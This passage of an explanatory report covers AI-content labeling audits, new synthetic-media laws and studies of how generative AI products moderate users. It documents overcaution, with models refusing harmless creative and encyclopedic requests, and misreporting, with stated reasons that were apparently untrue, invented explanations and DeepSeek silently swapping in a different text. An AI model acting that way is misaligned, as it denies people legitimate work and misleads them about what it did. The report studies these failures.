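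Google funded the study and employs co-author Kurt Thomas. It also owns YouTube, one of the platforms studied. The team published its dataset, so others can check the counts, and the study's recommendations would add to YouTube's duties.

### Do platforms follow their own labeling rules?

Both Chicago teams acknowledged that a platform's practice may differ from its published rules. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested this for AI labels in an audit published in October 2025. It put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

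All five platforms are among the 18 in the disclosure and labeling row of the table above. For these five, at least, being in that row is evidence that they promise labeling, not that they do it reliably.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* described a second audit in March 2026 that used more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

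Poor coordination between companies explains some of the failures. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognized some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, a widely used standard for recording a file's origin, even though Meta helps lead the group behind it.

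Marks can also disappear after someone uploads a file. The AI Incident Database reproduces a Washington Post report on a test in which no platform preserved a video's Content Credentials for users to see. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

These were fairly easy cases because the content came from well-known generators, most of which mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, so platforms probably do worse with deliberate fakes. The published results do not show how often platforms put AI labels on genuine photographs, which is the error an appeal would correct. The audits also did not test whether platforms remove AI-generated misinformation under their existing rules, which is the most common approach in the 2026 study.

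Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives totals for content carrying its "AI info" label, but calculating the share of AI-generated content that Meta labels would also require the amount that has no label.

### What has changed in platforms' rules

Companies can leave statements online after changing the policies they describe. The 2026 study quotes a Meta article stating that nearly 100 independent fact-checkers would continue to review false and misleading AI-generated content. The team collected its data in spring 2025, but Meta had announced that January that it would end outside fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The statement could still hold in other countries, but scraping the article would not reveal that part of it is out of date. The 2024 study is also dated, and it notes a large shift in Twitter's rules after the platform became X.

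In 2026 several large platforms began limiting the reach of some AI-generated content. In the 2025 data, mainly smaller creative sites did this. Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, reports that LinkedIn added a button for reporting "AI slop" in July and that Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed two days later. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, Instagram told accounts built around an AI persona to add a label or lose recommendations. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, reports that YouTube began labeling AI-generated music in October.

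On December 2, Instagram announced that it would also stop recommending realistic AI-generated images and videos that creators fail to label. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as stricter enforcement of an existing requirement. For images, it looks more like a new requirement, because a Meta help page had required labels on realistic video and audio but explicitly exempted images. Creators who think Instagram has made a mistake can request a review, much as Gao and colleagues recommended. But enforcement will depend on detection, and Instagram had the worst results in the March audit.

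### New laws on synthetic media

When Gao and colleagues wrote their paper, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on all kinds of AI-generated content online. The EU and California have since introduced their own duties, and a US federal law on intimate images has taken full effect. These new laws concern where content came from or whether someone consented to it, and none requires a platform to remove a statement because it is false.

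The EU's AI transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Businesses and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

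A person who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media is exempt, so the platform's own rules still matter most for many misleading posts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* give examples and refer companies to a voluntary code of practice. The guidelines meet only part of the authors' request for standard guidelines, because they address those who make and use AI systems and do not cover how platforms should moderate users' posts.

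In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. According to the FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces the act's removal rules, platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way to request removal. They must take down the images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike copyright law, the act has no counter-notice process for people who believe a removal was wrong.

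California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that AI services with more than one million monthly users must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool. Ten days later, Indicator reported finding detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one.

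The part of the act most relevant to the two policy studies takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large platforms must then detect data about a file's origin and show users whether AI generated or altered the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. Until now, showing this information has been largely a voluntary promise, which the platforms in Indicator's audits often failed to keep. The new requirement will not help with files that carry no origin data. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* described a pending bill that would extend the act to smaller AI services and drop the optional visible label.

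## What users of generative AI products experience when they are moderated

A social network moderates posts that users have already written, while the maker of a generative AI product such as ChatGPT usually acts before anyone else sees the user's request or the system's output. It can block the request, train the model to decline it, or filter the finished text or picture. No other reader can report a harmful result, and a user whose request fails has no finished work to show in an appeal.

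In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and four colleagues, including Feamster, studied both the rules of generative AI products and what users said about them.

### What the products' policies cover

The team started from a ranking of popular AI products and kept the text and image generators made by US companies. They left out Character.AI because it is for role-playing, then added products from other lists and from large technology companies. The final 14 were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, NovelAI, Perplexity, xAI, You.com and five image generators, including Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. The researchers searched each company's site by hand between September and December 2024 and found moderation rules on 44 pages.

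All the products except NovelAI prohibited four kinds of content: harmful material, violations of privacy or copyright, misleading material, and sexual or violent material. Social platforms often let users filter out sexual or violent posts, while many AI products ban such content outright. Twelve products also had rules about what users do with the output later, although a company can do little to enforce them. Eight prohibited passing off AI output as human work.

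Rules on misleading content can block many requests. Gao and colleagues cite a news report that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US presidential candidates before the 2024 election. With a blanket refusal, the company doesn't have to judge whether each image would deceive anyone, but it can also block images that are obviously cartoons.

Seven products' policies mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. Five companies that build their own models said they also trained them to give safer output. Few gave details. One Firefly policy, for example, says only that Adobe may "use available technologies, vendors, or processes".

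Ten policies described blocking requests or removing output, five tied account restrictions specifically to prohibited content, and three mentioned warnings. Except for certain illegal material, the penalties did not depend on the type of violation. Twelve policies made users responsible for the output as well as the request. This rule is harsher than it would be on a social network, because users cannot fully control what an AI system produces.

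Only five products explained how to report problematic output other than copyright infringement, though others may have feedback buttons that their policies don't mention. Five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, mostly for account restrictions rather than blocked requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt. The 2024 study found similarly little information about redress on social platforms.

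### What users described on Reddit

In October 2024 the team searched seven Reddit forums about six of the products for 16 keywords, such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse". The search returned 5,185 posts. Three researchers read them and kept 1,123 that gave an opinion on moderation or described it during creative work such as writing fiction or making pictures. Those posts had 33,465 comments. The team analyzed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments, with at least two people coding each one. New themes stopped appearing about halfway through.

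For all six products, the sample included examples of moderation blocking requests for content such as pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of three products said they were glad of this. One was relieved that OpenAI's image generator would not make fake pictures that could be used as evidence of adultery.

Users also described six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Products (of six) | Example |
|---|---|---|
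| Refusing a harmless request | 5 | Midjourney rejected a kitchen picture because of the word "cutting" in "cutting board" |
| Treating similar requests differently | 5 | Copilot's image generator refused to show one pair of superheroes marrying but accepted another pair |
| Ignoring the context of creative work | 6 | Midjourney rejected Halloween pictures because the prompts mentioned blood |
| Explaining decisions poorly | 5 | ChatGPT could not say why it had withheld one of four sketches of foxes |
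| Publishing vague criteria | 3 | A Midjourney user could not tell whether the nudity rule covered male torsos |
| Handling appeals badly | 3 | A user waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account |

Some of the refusals concerned misleading content. One user asked Gemini for a picture of the 6th Army besieging King's Landing, the capital in *Game of Thrones*. Gemini refused because the picture would combine a real army with a fictional city, though hardly anyone would mistake it for news.

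Poor explanations make the other failures worse. When a separate filter blocks a picture, the chatbot may have no information about why, so it can make up a reason if the user asks for one. One user of OpenAI's image generator received so many unexpected warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and eventually stopped using it.

The study has no category for harmful output that the filters missed. Its keywords and manual selection favored posts about refusals, and someone who deliberately obtains prohibited material has little reason to complain. The study's conclusion that moderation blocks most malicious requests goes further than its evidence, which shows only that moderation blocks some. One report of missed harms appears in *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), where the anonymous blog The AI Downside relays a user's claim on Google's developer forum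 that Gemini's filters refused innocent creative work while letting explicit images through. This is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a strict filter can still be inaccurate.

The Reddit posts cannot show how common any of these failures are, because people are more likely to post about a refusal that annoys them than about an ordinary session. Perplexity contributed only one post and three comments to the sample, so the difference between a count of five products and a count of six means little. Because the search had no starting date, some complaints may concern versions that companies had already replaced.

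### How often AI models refuse

Estimating rates requires sending a model many requests and recording the results. Dai, Lurie and colleagues did this repeatedly between July and September 2025 for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as abortion, policing and religion. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels text as harmful or acceptable.

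Refusals were uncommon. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, while DeepSeek refused about 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusal rates varied widely by subject, and DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on topics that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2.4%, usually for violence. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

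Most of the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 was in those that gave the article's length as a reason. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models would have refused a little over 1% of the time. Length may not always have been the real reason, however. GPT-4.1 gave it as a reason for not repeating an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

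The other stated reasons were often doubtful too, as Reddit users had complained. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Tech bro" on the grounds that it contained recent claims about real people that the model could not verify, but it repeated many other articles containing such claims. Concern about misinformation can thus keep users from seeing openly available, sourced material.

The study also supports users' complaints about inconsistency. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 articles (5.6% of the collection) on some attempts and refused them on others. When Dai and colleagues then ran an article on anti-abortion movements 100 more times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times, though it had not refused it before. Some Reddit users suspected that companies had secret rules or treated certain accounts differently, but chance could explain many of their examples.

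Refusals also changed without announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing two articles related to abortion. The researchers noted that both changes coincided with political news but could not establish a connection. Each topic had only about ten articles, so a few refusals can change these percentages a lot.

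Repeating an encyclopedia article is also quite different from writing a horror story. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, came closer to creative work by testing five moderation systems on film and television plots, among other texts. They treated a plot as acceptable if the film or show had an age rating suitable for 13-year-olds. For systems that simply flag a text or let it pass, they measured how unevenly errors fall on an identity group *i* with a ratio:

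speech suppression for group *i* = (share of acceptable texts about *i* that the system flags) ÷ (share of all acceptable texts that it flags)

A value of 1 means the group fares no worse than average. Anthropic's model Claude, which the team used as a moderator, flagged about 8% of acceptable texts in the collections meant to resemble AI output, but about 25% of those about men, a ratio of roughly 3. Part of this gap may arise because different groups appear in different kinds of plots. To isolate the effect of identity words, the researchers also tested short phrases that were identical except for those words. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged phrases with LGBT terms at 3.6 times its average rate, but almost never wrongly flagged phrases about most other groups.

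The reasons for wrong flags tended to follow stereotypes. The systems more often flagged text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Violence was the most common theme in a sample of the wrongly flagged plots, which fits the complaints of fiction writers on Reddit. Proebsting and colleagues tested filters separately from the consumer products, so their figures are not the error rates a ChatGPT or Claude user would see.

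Many refusals of harmless requests probably happen because training a model to reject dangerous requests also makes it reject ones that merely resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. The cutting board case on Midjourney is the same kind of error.

More recent figures depend heavily on what researchers count as a refusal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), models declined to help with between 1% (GPT-5.5) and 10% (Grok 4.3) of political requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 3%. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion, but a refusal there meant declining to take a position, which many people would prefer a chatbot to do.

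A low refusal rate is also not always good, because models should refuse some requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biology questions, so it includes a separate set of 15 requests that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A check like this can detect missed harms, which the Reddit study could not do.

### What the researchers recommended

Gao and colleagues asked companies to put all their moderation rules on one page and to explain clearly how to report harmful output and appeal decisions. After a block, the product should show the user which rule the content may have broken and whether the problem was in the user's request or the product's output.

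They also wanted companies to publish any lists of banned words. This would spare honest users from guessing, but it would also help people avoid the filter, a drawback the paper does not address. Naming only the word that caused a particular block would reveal less.

The researchers preferred "soft moderation" to outright refusal when a system is likely to be wrong. Soft moderation could be a warning, a masked picture or a modified answer. They cited an earlier study in which unexplained denials frustrated users most, and users were more satisfied when the system completed a related task instead. They also suggested letting users adjust filters for different tasks, so that a novelist could allow more violence. Malicious users and children could abuse this, so the researchers would limit it to people with a good record and add parental controls. A company would then have to keep and judge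 each user's history, which would reduce users' privacy.

### What companies have changed

OpenAI has moved toward softer refusals. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published rules that let developers and users adjust its models' behavior within limits they cannot override. According to heise online's *Model Specs*, the company described the update as a commitment to "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the training it introduced with GPT-5 that August, which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe. The model can give a limited answer to a question about igniting fireworks without having to decide whether the user is planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse.

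Partial answers are close to soft moderation, but they can make refusals harder to notice. Dai and colleagues object to undisclosed omissions because the user cannot tell that anything is missing. In one of their examples, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead produced a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A partial answer meets the Chicago team's request for explanation only if the user is told what was left out and why.

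Appeals have changed less. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify users of enforcement actions and the reasons for them, and that users can appeal by email. Its examples of enforcement actions include account restrictions and limits on sharing, but not refused requests. The page also lists blocklists among OpenAI's detection methods but doesn't publish their contents. Anthropic offers an appeal form for people whose accounts it has banned.

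Anthropic also publishes figures on those appeals. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), a later update, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
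| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. The higher success rate could mean that the company made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or both. Because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, this rate can't be used as the error rate for all bans. The totals also include bans for reasons unrelated to content, such as opening an account in an unsupported country. In October, Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic's new usage policy had expanded the grounds for a ban to include repeated abuse of Claude.

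Users still describe the kind of confusion in the Reddit posts. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had shut down accounts. A support reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told affected users to open a ticket. In another thread with the same title, a user whose account OpenAI had shut down quoted a July 2026 reply upholding the company's decision to issue a "warning". These are individual complaints, but they show that users can have an appeal process and still get no usable explanation.

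On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that its search function must now meet duties on risk assessment, independent audits, data access and transparency reporting. Those duties could give outsiders better evidence about moderation in search, but they do not let a novelist appeal when ChatGPT refuses a scene.
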